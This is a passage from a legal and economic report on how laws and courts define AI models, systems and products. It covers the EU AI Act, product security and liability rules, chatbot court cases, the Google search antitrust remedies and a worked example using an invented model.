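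The evidence for this line of descent is strong where a document cites the OECD, as the American one does. The AI Act is more complicated because the OECD revised its own definition partly to align with the EU's work, so the influence ran both ways. The academic search also covered only papers in English.

### Trained parameters and architecture

The old idea of a model as a representation fits language models badly. After pretraining, GPT-3 was a model of its training text in the everyday sense, because it imitated that text as accurately as possible. Fine-tuning made it a less accurate imitation, for example by reducing offensive language, but people don't usually consider the fine-tuned version less of a model. Sun and colleagues therefore define a model by its function, as the part that does the reasoning or holds the knowledge.

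For today's neural networks, they propose a narrower definition that people can check. An AI model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects them.

To sort the parts of a typical product, they took three criteria from the OECD's 2024 text. A part of the model must be a core component that the system needs in order to produce outputs, its parameters must change during training, and they must usually stay fixed after release. They then reduced these to two questions: whether something is a component of the system, and whether it consists of trained parameters. The answers are:

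| Part of the product | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Counts as an input, or as configuration if the system stores it | No | No |
| Retrieval database (documents the system looks up while answering) | Yes, if built into the system | No | No |
| Temperature (a setting for how random the output is) | No, a setting | No | No |
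| Filter that follows hand-written rules | Yes | No | No |
| Trained filter | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Architecture is an exception. It contains no trained numbers, but they include it because the weights are useless without it.

Under a further rule, several trained parts count as one model if they work together to produce a single result and cannot do so separately. An adapter and its base model are therefore one model, as is a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each piece of input to a few of its many specialised sections.

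Many retrieval tools find relevant documents with a small neural network that converts text into lists of numbers. That network has trained weights, so it should count as a model in its own right. Sun and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they describe retrieval as merely fetching data.

Most other changes are easy to classify using the line. A company that rewrites a system prompt or replaces the documents in an archive has changed its system, and a company that fine-tunes has changed the model. The classification doesn't show a regulator which change is more dangerous. Sun and colleagues leave open when a modification is large enough to create a new model, whether a company creates one by altering the architecture's calculations without changing the weights, and whether the tools an AI agent uses belong to the system.

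They use the line between model and service to assign responsibility. Companies can divide duties differently by contract, as long as an identifiable company holds each duty. If the line stops matching who controls what, they think regulators should revise or abandon it. They also advise against stretching the word "model" when a rule needs to reach further. For example, a legislator who wants to cover recommendation services with no identifiable model should name those services in the statute.

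### The problem of trained filters

Sun and colleagues classify safety filters in two ways. In their tables, a filter may be part of the model if it has trained parameters. In their discussion of the AI Act, they call output filters system components, with no exception for trained ones.

Their own rule about combined parts can reconcile the two. A typical trained filter reads a piece of text and decides whether to block it. It produces its own result and would work equally well on text from a different chatbot, so it is a separate model inside the same system, not part of the model that answers the user. This reconciliation would fail for a filter that reads the main model's intermediate calculations instead of its text. Such a filter is useless without that particular model, so the rule would treat it as part of the model, as it does an adapter.

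Whether a filter counts as part of the model hardly matters for the threshold on modified models. Training a filter normally takes a tiny fraction of the main model's compute, so a company that replaced one would stay far below a third of that compute. The question matters more for testing, because an auditor who examines "the model" needs to know whether to leave the filter on.

Under the AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk may use filters to meet its duties. The EU's code of practice for these providers lists filters and staged API access among the suitable safeguards, so a duty attached to the model can require work on the system. A provider can keep its filters running if it sells hosted access but not if it publishes the weights, so the same filter is much weaker evidence of safety for published weights, wherever one draws the line between model and service.

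Sun and colleagues think that selling weights, filters and a system prompt as a bundle should not affect the seller's duties, and that the seller of any product that clearly contains a model remains a model provider. They support a proposal that providers state in advance, in their documentation, where they consider the model to end. This would help auditors but also let the seller define the product, though that matters less if the duties apply to the whole bundle anyway.

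### An app's instructions and a database of faces

A Chinese criminal case depended on much the same division. AlienChat was an "emotional companionship" chatbot that a Shanghai company built in 2023 on another company's language model. Cao (2026) describes that model as an overseas one. By the time police detained AlienChat's two developers in April 2024, it had 116,000 registered users, and 24,000 subscribers had paid more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to ComplexDiscovery. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both developers of producing obscene materials for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

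The developers argued that the language model could already write sexual content and that their app only exposed that ability. But they had modified the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed how users interacted with the characters, and the court treated this as evidence that they had deliberately encouraged explicit conversations.

Sun and colleagues' definitions give the same result, because the developers changed the system without changing the model. But the definitions only identify who made each part. Showing that the prompts caused the explicit content would require sending the model the same requests with and without the prompts and comparing the replies. Even if the model had produced similar text without them, the developers might still be guilty, because they chose to sell access to it and knew what it wrote.

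The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court began hearing the developers' appeal in January 2026 and adjourned it for expert opinions on the technology, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) reported that the two sides disagreed about basic technical issues and that the court was considering whether to appoint experts itself.

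In the United States, the 2022 settlement of the American Civil Liberties Union's lawsuit against Clearview AI separated the model from the data around it. Clearview's facial recognition network converts a photograph into a list of numbers, or faceprint, and compares it with faceprints stored in a database. By 2024 the database held more than 50 billion images. Clearview agreed to deny database access to most private organisations nationwide, and to everyone in Illinois for five years. It could still sell the recognition algorithm without the database, and it admitted no liability.

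By Sun and colleagues' definitions, the network's weights are the model and the stored faceprints are part of the system, so the settlement restricted the system but not the model. This was probably enough to prevent much of the harm, because a buyer of the algorithm alone can't identify a stranger without its own collection of named photographs. The settlement did not address what the network had learned from photographs used in training. Sun and colleagues would treat a dispute about training data as a dispute about the model, although by their own definition training data is neither a parameter nor architecture. It makes more sense to hold the company that trained the model responsible for the data.

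Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia considered the whole process, from collecting photographs to matching faces. They concluded that faceprints were biometric data linked to identifiable people, so data protection law applied to them.

### Remote processing that a product needs

Some laws don't use the word "model" and instead cover software based on what it does for the product. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements". Manufacturers have had to report exploited weaknesses and severe incidents since September 11, 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027.

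Under Article 3, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), a product includes its "remote data processing", which is processing at a distance that meets two conditions. The manufacturer must have designed and developed the software or be responsible for it, and the product must be unable to perform "one of its functions" without the processing. Sorena's *remote data processing solutions*, a compliance vendor's guide, gives the Act's preamble example of a mobile app that needs an API from its manufacturer.

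Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker's hosted service counts as part of a product if even one of the product's functions depends on it. Suppose a photo editor runs on a laptop and has a single button that sends the picture to the maker's hosted AI model. The hosted model is part of the product because the button doesn't work without it, even though everything else works offline. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) describes the rule as covering remote processing essential to a product's core functions, which is narrower than the Act's wording.

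In July 2025 the industry body DIGITALEUROPE complained that the EU Cyber Resilience Act's language on cloud services was contradictory (*Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA*, 2025). It asked the European Commission to state that hosted software, which runs entirely on the seller's computers, is not a product by itself. The Commission largely agreed in its guidance of July 27, 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software that only runs remotely is normally outside the Act, because a user must download, install or otherwise receive the software and operate it on their own side. The guidance is not binding, and DLA Piper notes that other EU security laws already apply to hosted services.

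These rules treat hosted access to a language model in three ways:

- **API access sold on its own** is normally a service outside the Act, because the customer never receives the software that does the work.
- **The developer's own phone app** is a product. The hosted model is part of it, since the app could not answer a question without it.
- **Another company's phone app that calls the API** is a product too, but the hosted model probably isn't part of it, because the app's maker neither developed the model nor is responsible for its design.

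If the developer offers the same assistant through a web browser, with nothing to install, the Act may not cover it, even if the model, the servers and any security flaws are identical.

The dependence test can also encourage odd designs. The photo editor's maker could include a small local model that does the job badly when the laptop is offline, then argue that the editor can perform all its functions without the hosted model. In 1997 Microsoft claimed that Windows would not work without the browser's code, to keep the two together and escape a ban. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a seller has a reason to claim the opposite, because dependence brings more of its software under the rules.

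Bundles also raise the question of how many products there are. Orrick explains that a module of a larger program is a product in its own right if the seller offers it for separate purchase, licence or subscription. An installed office suite with an optional AI drafting module could therefore be two products, and the seller could make them one by no longer offering the module separately. The D.C. Circuit criticised this kind of test in 1998 for making the answer depend on the seller's marketing. Less is at stake here because the module's code still has to be secure as part of the suite.

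The Act also puts certain products in stricter classes according to their core function. Adding an AI assistant to an office suite does not move the suite into a stricter class, but the maker must still address the assistant's risks when assessing the suite's security.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose, significantly changes its security risks or affects its compliance with the Act's requirements. If a company reconfigures a chatbot app so that it can run commands on the user's computer, the change could easily be substantial under this test. It would still be far below the AI Act's threshold for a modified model, because it takes no training compute.

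### Software as a product in EU liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets injured people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive defines software as a product, and its preamble adds that this holds however the software is supplied, whether on a device or through the cloud.

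An API is therefore much easier to classify as a product under the directive than under the Cyber Resilience Act. A company that hosts a language model and sells access to it is supplying software, whether or not the customer downloads anything. The preamble lists "AI systems" as an example of software but does not mention models. This omission should rarely matter for an API, because a hosted model already has an interface and configuration. It could matter for a bare file of weights, which does nothing until someone adds software to run it.

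If another company builds an app on the API and the app injures someone, both companies may be liable. The app's maker is the manufacturer of the finished product. The model's provider may be the manufacturer of a defective component if it agreed to the integration and the defect in the model made the app defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company without working out how they divided the work.

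Hosted software also remains under its maker's control after the sale. A chair maker can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect did not exist when the chair went on sale, but a software maker cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update it supplied or failed to supply.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. A bank that loses money because a hosted model gave it a wrong figure has no claim under the directive and would have to rely on its contract. The directive also excludes information as such, so an e-book's content is not a product, although the program that displays it is. A chatbot's harmful answer is hard to classify because it is information that the software itself generated.

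### A chatbot app in a Florida court

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether a chatbot app was a product or a service in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character A.I., an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, arguing in part that the app was a service, so product liability law did not apply.

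Florida's law makes a seller strictly liable for a defective product but doesn't define "product". The legal summary it follows gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and they disagree about social media. A California state court said Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court in the state allowed product liability claims about specific features of social media platforms.

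Judge Anne Conway relied partly on a Florida case about Lyft, the ride-hailing company. A person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed. Conway applied the same distinction, treating Character A.I. as a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app".

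Some of the alleged defects clearly concern design. The app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, and did not let them exclude indecent content. Conway also classed the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and writing "uhm", as design. She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content.

This line is hard to draw for a language model, because the stuttering and the remarks about suicide are both text produced by the same weights. They differ in the evidence that the company made a choice. A plaintiff who can point to a training method, an instruction or a missing filter has a claim about design, even if the harm came through words. The Shanghai court also focused on the developers' choices.

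At this stage, Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she decided only that the claims could go forward. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* overstates this early decision by a single trial judge. Garcia's lawyers also went further than Conway, who wrote about the app. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they described the central question as whether the large language model is a defective product.

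Conway did consider the model separately when she dealt with Google. Garcia alleged that Google had first built the model underlying the app, and Conway let the claim that Google was liable as a component maker proceed. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and intellectual property, and had supplied the computing services the app needed to run. It would not have been enough that Character Technologies used techniques similar to ones Google had published.

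A company that sells the same API to thousands of customers would seldom take a substantial part in integrating it into any one app. In an earlier case that Conway cited, even a company that had designed car seats with the car maker had not taken a substantial part in integrating them into the car. The model's provider could still be liable if the model itself was defective, but that is difficult to prove for something with no single purpose. The app's maker and the model's provider would probably blame each other's product. AlienChat's developers, for example, blamed the model.

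### One API under four approaches

| | API access sold on its own | The developer's own phone app | Another company's app that uses the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with Sun and colleagues' line | A system that contains a model, so the duties of a model provider apply | Same, and the app is the developer's system | The app is the other company's system, and the model remains the developer's |
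| Cyber Resilience Act | Normally a service outside the Act | One product that includes the hosted model | The app is a product, probably without the hosted model |
| Product Liability Directive | A product | A product | The app is a product and the model may be a component of it |
| Florida law after *Garcia* | Undecided | A product, for claims about its design | The app is a product for claims about its design, and the model may be a component |

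The AI Act lists an API as a way to put a model on the market. But an API is also an interface, and Sun and colleagues treat an interface as part of the system, so by their definition nobody can sell hosted access to a model alone. Hosted access still carries a model provider's duties under their approach to bundling, because a seller keeps those duties whenever the product contains a model.

The other rows differ partly because the laws have different purposes. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to maintain the security of software that people install, and EU legislators had already written other security rules for hosted services. The directive covers injuries, and where the software ran makes no difference to an injured person. A developer that stops offering its phone app and sends everyone to a website could escape the Cyber Resilience Act, but it would remain liable for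 injuries under the directive.

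## Competition authorities and courts define AI products, 2024 to 2026

Unlike laws on product security and injuries, competition law depends on what people would use if a chatbot disappeared, so courts and authorities have had to decide how far chatbots compete with search engines and with each other. A case about Google Search produced the most detailed American definition of AI products.

### How a search case reached chatbots

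The Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the Washington court that heard the Windows and Meta cases, ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany search results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine. Those deals covered about half of all searches in the United States.

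Chatbots played almost no part in that ruling, and no witness at the 2023 trial described them as a near-term threat to search engines. At the 2025 hearing on remedies, the first witness made them a central issue. Mehta disliked having to predict the result, and according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, he wrote that the case required the court to "gaze into a crystal ball".

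In his remedies opinion in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), Mehta found that chatbots and search engines partly overlap. Tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they used to get from a search engine. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But people rarely used chatbots to reach a particular website or to shop, and they also used them to write text and code, which search engines don't do. Google's searches in the United States had grown by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results.

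On this evidence, a chatbot was only a partial substitute for a search engine. Mehta didn't have to decide whether the two belonged in one market, because he was writing a remedy for a monopoly he had already found. A remedy can extend beyond the monopolised market if the defendant might use the same methods in a neighbouring one. The precedent came from the Windows litigation, in which Judge Kollar-Kotelly ordered Microsoft in 2002 to disclose technical information to makers of server operating systems, although the case had mainly concerned browsers and Java. The D.C. Circuit upheld this requirement in 2004.

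Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. But he extended the ban on exclusive deals to generative AI and let AI companies receive some of the data and search results that Google must supply to competitors. The judgment therefore needed a definition of a generative AI product.

### Too broad, too narrow

The plaintiffs proposed to cover any software, service or feature that "involves or makes use of" generative AI. Google proposed several narrower terms for particular products and categories. In December 2025 Mehta combined the two. Under the final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a "GenAI Product" is any "application, software, service, feature, tool, functionality, or product" that meets two conditions:

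- It uses generative AI, meaning machine learning that creates new content such as text, images or code.
- One of its principal functions is "answering information-seeking prompts across a wide variety of topics", drawing on a broad range of public information.

Mehta, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, took the first condition from the plaintiffs and the second from Google. He explained in the opinion issued with the judgment that the first condition alone would cover a "near infinite swath" of products unrelated to search. The plaintiffs had said they didn't mean to include AI features in Google's Photos, Gmail or Drive that are unrelated to finding information, but their wording plainly covered them. Google's wording was too narrow, because it might have covered only the Gemini chatbot, the Google Assistant or a mobile app.

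| Google product | Plaintiffs' wording | Google's wording | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini mobile app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A general chatbot that people use only through a website | Covered | Possibly not | Covered |
| A tool that removes people from photographs | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A coding tool | Covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless answering general questions is also a principal function |

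Because the definition says "among its principal functions", it still covers a chatbot that also writes poems and code. This wording is useful for general-purpose software. Like the 2002 Windows judgment, the definition identifies the defendant's software by function, but it omits the earlier judgment's tests of separate distribution and trademarks, both of which Microsoft could control.

The definition doesn't settle the old problem of which unit to examine, a whole application or a feature within it. Suppose Google adds a side panel to Gmail that answers questions on any subject. The panel is a "feature" whose principal function is answering questions, so it falls within the definition. Gmail falls outside it because it is an "application" whose principal function is email. Building the panel into Gmail would not exempt the panel from the rules, but lawyers could still argue about whether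 a rule against tying a GenAI product then applies to the whole of Gmail.

The definition also overlaps with the judgment's definition of a general search engine, which covers software that responds to a query or prompt with links and other relevant information and tries to meet a broad range of needs. A chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources could be both. The overlap mostly causes no trouble because the judgment treats the two categories the same way. It bans exclusive deals for both and counts a provider of either as a "Competitor".

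### Bundles that Google can still ship

Google may not require phone makers to take Gemini in order to get its app store, and it may not pay them to keep other chatbots off a phone. It may pay for placement under agreements lasting no more than a year, but a payment for putting Gemini on one device cannot depend on what the phone maker does with Search, Chrome or Gemini on another device. The drafters defined "device" as a single physical unit and specified that two Samsung Galaxy S25s are two devices. Without that example, Google might have argued that a payment covering every S25 concerned only one device.

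The judgment still lets Google supply its search app, Assistant and AI products in one installation package, as long as the phone maker can disable users' access to whatever it has declined to license. The code can stay on the phone, as it could under the January 1998 deal over Internet Explorer. Hiding the code makes more sense here than in a tying dispute, because Mehta's aim was to open up default placement, and a disabled app has no placement. This arrangement also makes it unnecessary to decide whether the package contains one product or three.

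### Who counts as a competitor

A company can buy Google's data and search results only if it is a "Qualified Competitor". It must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search or search ads. Mehta added "or with" to the plaintiffs' wording, so a company that offers a chatbot but has no search engine can qualify.

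Google wanted each company to requalify every year because it feared that some would take the data and then drop their plans to compete. The plaintiffs called the requirement red tape. Mehta sided with Google because an audit would catch such a company only after the harm was done. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily.

Chatbot companies want the search data because people ask chatbots so many unusual questions. An OpenAI witness, Nick Turley, estimated that a bit more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on rare queries, according to the full remedies opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). Search engines learn to answer rare queries by processing many of them. Of 3.7 million distinct phrases searched on Google or Bing over a week, 93% appeared only on Google.

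The judgment requires Google to provide parts of its web index and the user data behind certain ranking models. Google does not have to disclose its algorithms or any large language model that has been through post-training.

Google must also supply search results through an API, for up to 40% of a competitor's U.S. queries in the first year and a declining share after that. Only queries from human users qualify, which excludes "synthetic queries." That rule suits a search engine, where a person types a phrase and gets a page of results, but a chatbot may turn one question into several searches that the user didn't write. If those searches count as synthetic, the companies that the court meant to include would get much less from this provision than Microsoft or DuckDuckGo.

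### The appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the rulings (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). The Department of Justice and the states filed their own appeals on February 3 (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026).

Google disputes the general search market itself and argues that generative AI was not part of that market or of the original violation. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) responds that Google itself proposed extending the ban on exclusive deals to AI products, and has not explained why the ban may cover them but the duties to share data may not.

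One possible explanation is that the ban stops Google from repeating its illegal conduct with a new product, while the sharing duties require it to help particular companies. One of them may be OpenAI, which by its own calculation had about 85% of the U.S. chatbot market in December 2024, compared with Gemini's 7%. The government's better argument is that OpenAI needs help with search, where it is small and has the same shortage of data as other newcomers.

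The parties also disagree about the Windows precedent. Google says that Microsoft's remedy covered software that could help rival operating systems, whereas chatbots do not help rival search engines. The government replies that chatbots can send people to search engines, and that the case for including a product is even stronger if it threatens Google's monopoly directly. The second point seems right, since the remedy is meant to restore competition. But if chatbots threaten search more directly, Google has more reason to argue that they already belong in the same market and that its share is overstated.

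In their cross-appeal, the government and the states ask for the ban on payments that Mehta refused. The D.C. Circuit has scheduled oral arguments for January in both this case and the FTC's appeal against Meta, as Perlman reported in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026). At a hearing on October 30, 2026, Mehta expressed concern about delays in preparing the remedies, according to Koenig in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026).

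### The chatbot market in *xAI v. Apple and OpenAI*

In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging that Apple's arrangement to integrate ChatGPT into its products is exclusive and illegal. According to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*, they allege in the complaint that Apple has 65% of the U.S. smartphone market and OpenAI has 80% of the generative AI chatbot market.

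Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss X Corp and xAI's competition suit against Apple and OpenAI on November 13, 2025. He gave no reasons in his written order and told both sides to file further arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). He also said the order was not a judgment on the merits, as CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* reported. The order therefore does not establish that generative AI chatbots are a market.

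The result may depend on which products count. Mehta's opinion includes Google's estimates of daily queries in late March 2025: 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, over 200 million for Meta AI, about 140 million for Gemini, 75 million for Grok, 50 million for DeepSeek and 30 million for Perplexity. The opinion also says that people make billions of Google searches a day. Taking "billions" to mean only two billion, ChatGPT's share would be:

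| Products in the market | ChatGPT's share of daily queries |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity | 88% |
| The same, plus Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek | 71% |
| The same six, plus Google Search | 32% or less |

The top row is close to OpenAI's own figure of 85%, which also left out Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek. The comparison is rough, because one chatbot conversation may replace several searches and the estimates may not cover the same countries. Still, OpenAI's share would exceed the usual American minimum for a monopoly, about two-thirds, only if the market excludes search engines. Apple's alleged 65% share of smartphones is slightly below that minimum.

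Mehta's evidence would help both sides. A search engine can tell someone when a museum opens, but it can't replace a chatbot for writing code. If one company owned every chatbot and made them all slightly worse, it would keep the coders but might lose many of the others. As in the *Whole Foods* dispute, the outcome depends on how many people are in each group and whether the owner could treat them differently. A chatbot company probably could, for example by limiting only long coding sessions.

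The two cases also treat OpenAI's partnership with Apple differently. Mehta listed it among the signs that Google's rivals could get distribution for their AI products, while Musk's companies describe it as the means of shutting rivals out. Both can be true, since a deal that helps one challenger to Google reach users may also keep other chatbots out of the market.

### British and European lines within one service

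The UK's Competition and Markets Authority adopted a narrower definition than Mehta. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to impose rules of conduct. It included AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search, but left out the Gemini assistant and said it would keep that exclusion under review.

AI Mode and Gemini can answer the same question in much the same way, but the British designation covers AI Mode and not Gemini, while the American judgment covers both. The difference makes sense because the designation regulates a position that Google already holds in search, whereas Mehta wanted to stop Google from extending that position to a new product.

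The EU's Digital Services Act raises a similar problem for ChatGPT. The Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025. The European Commission then had to decide whether to treat all of ChatGPT as a search engine or only its search function.

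The narrower reading fits the definition better, because ChatGPT can answer from its weights without looking at any website. But it would be awkward to apply, because the software may search the web for one reply and not for the next, and the user may not notice. A duty to assess risks to users' mental health, for example, would then cover only some replies in a conversation. The broader reading avoids this problem but counts many things that involve no search as a search engine. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, lists search engines and virtual assistants among its services but has no separate category for chatbots.

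### Testing models with a price rise

Mehta's definition did not require the hypothetical monopolist test, under which a group of products is a market if a sole seller could profitably raise the price a little. A court defining a market for AI models may want to use the test, and API access seems at first to suit it well. Companies publish prices per million tokens, know exactly how much each customer buys, and can measure the computing cost of each request.

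Falling prices make the test harder to apply. Suppose a group of comparable models costs $10 per million tokens today, and competition would bring the price down to $4 within a year. A monopolist that owned all of them could cut the price to $4.20, a 58% reduction, and customers would still pay 5% more than under competition. An economist who instead tested a rise from $10 to $10.50 would make the cellophane error, because $10 is two and a half times the competitive price.

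The hypothetical monopolist test compares the monopolist's price with the price that would otherwise have held. US merger guidelines let the agencies use an expected future price for this comparison when innovation or entry is likely to change prices, but the benchmark then becomes a forecast. If the competitive price next year could plausibly be anywhere from $3 to $5, the uncertainty is much larger than the 5% price increase the test is meant to detect.

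The price per token may also be the wrong price to measure, because models can use different numbers of tokens on the same task. At $10 per million tokens, a task that takes 2,000 tokens costs two cents. If a newer model costs $6 per million but reasons at length and uses 5,000 tokens, the same task costs three cents. The token price has fallen by 40%, but the cost of the task has risen by half. Whether the customer is worse off depends on how much better the answer is, which again requires measuring quality.

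Customers' behavior is more useful evidence than posted prices. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to many companies' models through one API. New models gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. Some releases mainly took usage from existing models, while others mainly attracted new usage. Many apps used several models at once.

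These patterns suggest that models are not interchangeable, since an app that could do everything with the cheapest model would have little reason to pay for others. They do not establish how wide a market is, because a release changes price, ability and novelty together, while the test changes only price. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than a bank that has spent months testing one model. A better experiment would change the price of one model by a few per cent for a random group of customers and record which models they used instead.

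Many people use consumer chatbots free of charge, so a court might use outages as evidence, as Boasberg did in the Meta case. If ChatGPT went offline for a day, the increase in use of Gemini, Claude and Google Search would show which ones people regard as alternatives. This evidence would have the same limits as the evidence about TikTok.

### Many markets or one ecosystem

The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that often opposes antitrust intervention, says that AI is many markets and warns authorities against defining them too narrowly. In the ChatGPT calculation, for example, OpenAI looks like a monopolist if only three chatbots are counted, but like a challenger to a monopolist if search is included. A narrow definition is also likely to become outdated quickly, as "personal social networking" did in the Meta case.

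The law professors Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi have nearly the opposite worry, that current tools miss ecosystems, meaning groups of connected products in which a company strong in one can gain ground in others. Google's app store, search engine, browser and Gemini chatbot are an example. A phone maker that needs the app store may also accept Gemini, but an analysis confined to chatbots would show only that Gemini has a small share.

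The Google judgment gives some support to both sides. Mehta covered the app store, Search, Chrome and Gemini in one set of rules without finding that they formed a single market, so existing law can reach an ecosystem once a court has found a monopoly in part of it. But that finding came nearly four years after the complaint, and the judgment came after five. If a company has no monopoly in any of its products, a court has no similar starting point under the American law that Mehta applied. Defining the market as the whole ecosystem might not help, because it would also add every large competitor's products and reduce each company's share.

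## The tests applied to one frontier model

We can compare the methods directly by applying them to the invented model M, which its developer supplies in five forms. The developer sells API access to M, runs an assistant app on it and builds it into an office suite. An insurer has fine-tuned M on its claims letters, and the developer has published the weights of a smaller model distilled from M. As before, suppose training M took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

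The table shows the results for each form under three tests from competition law, the EU's one-third rule for modified models, and the line Sun and colleagues draw between a model and the system around it. It also lists any fact that a result depends on.

| Form of M | Separate demand: do buyers want the parts from different sellers? | 1998 test: do the parts make one integrated product? | Hypothetical monopolist: does it compete with API access to M? | One-third rule: is there a new provider? | Model or system? |
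|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Probably, for the model and its hosting | Depends on whether M runs better on the developer's own computers | The starting point, and the width of the market depends on how many customers would leave | No | M, inside a system |
| Assistant app | Probably, for the model and the app | Probably | Depends on how many buyers could use either | No | M, inside a second system |
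| Office suite | Yes, for the suite and the drafting tool | Depends on how the developer built the tool in | Probably not | No | M, inside a third system |
| Insurer's adapter | Depends on whether buyers want adapters from other companies | Hard to apply, because the buyer supplied one of the parts | No, unless the insurer sells it | No | M and the adapter, as one altered model |
| Distilled model | Yes, it runs without M | Nothing to integrate | Depends on the task | The rule does not apply to the developer's own changes | A separate model |

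### What the training records settle

The one-third rule and the line between model and system are the easiest to apply, because they depend on training records rather than on what customers want. The app and the suite add prompts, filters and an interface to M without any training, so neither one modifies it. The insurer did train M, but its run was about 18,000 times too small to make it a provider.

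The distilled model is harder to classify. It is a separate model by Sun and colleagues' definition because it has its own weights, but the European Commission's guidelines don't make clear whether a developer's small distilled model counts as the same model as the large one. The five forms therefore count as two models under Sun and colleagues' definition, or three if the insurer's fine-tuning created a new one, and possibly only one under the guidelines.

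The competition tests don't produce a total of this kind, because each compares particular things that buyers might want together or instead of each other. Under the separate demand test, an office suite and an AI assistant are clearly separate products, because people bought office software long before it contained an AI drafting tool and can buy an assistant without a suite. M and the distilled model are also clearly separate, because anyone can download and run the distilled model without M.

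### Hosting as a separate purchase

API access to M combines a set of weights with the computers that run them. Customers of open-weight models often choose the two separately. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the number of companies hosting models on the OpenRouter marketplace rose from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by the end of the year, and that some models had more than 20 hosts. Three of the four economists have positions at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell hosting, but anyone can check these counts on the marketplace's website.

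Customers have good reasons to care which host they use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that speed, delay, the length of text a service accepts and the way it reports errors varied materially between hosts, while listed prices varied less. Demirer and colleagues, however, found large price differences between hosts of the same open-weight model.

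M's customers cannot take its weights to another host, but they may still want to. Anthropic sells access to its closed Claude models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Demirer and colleagues found almost no difference in price between sellers of the same closed model, so customers who use a cloud service probably have reasons other than price, such as keeping their data in one place. This demand for a choice of host suggests that M and its hosting are two products. Patients in the hospital case likewise wanted to choose an anesthesiologist for an operation at a particular hospital.

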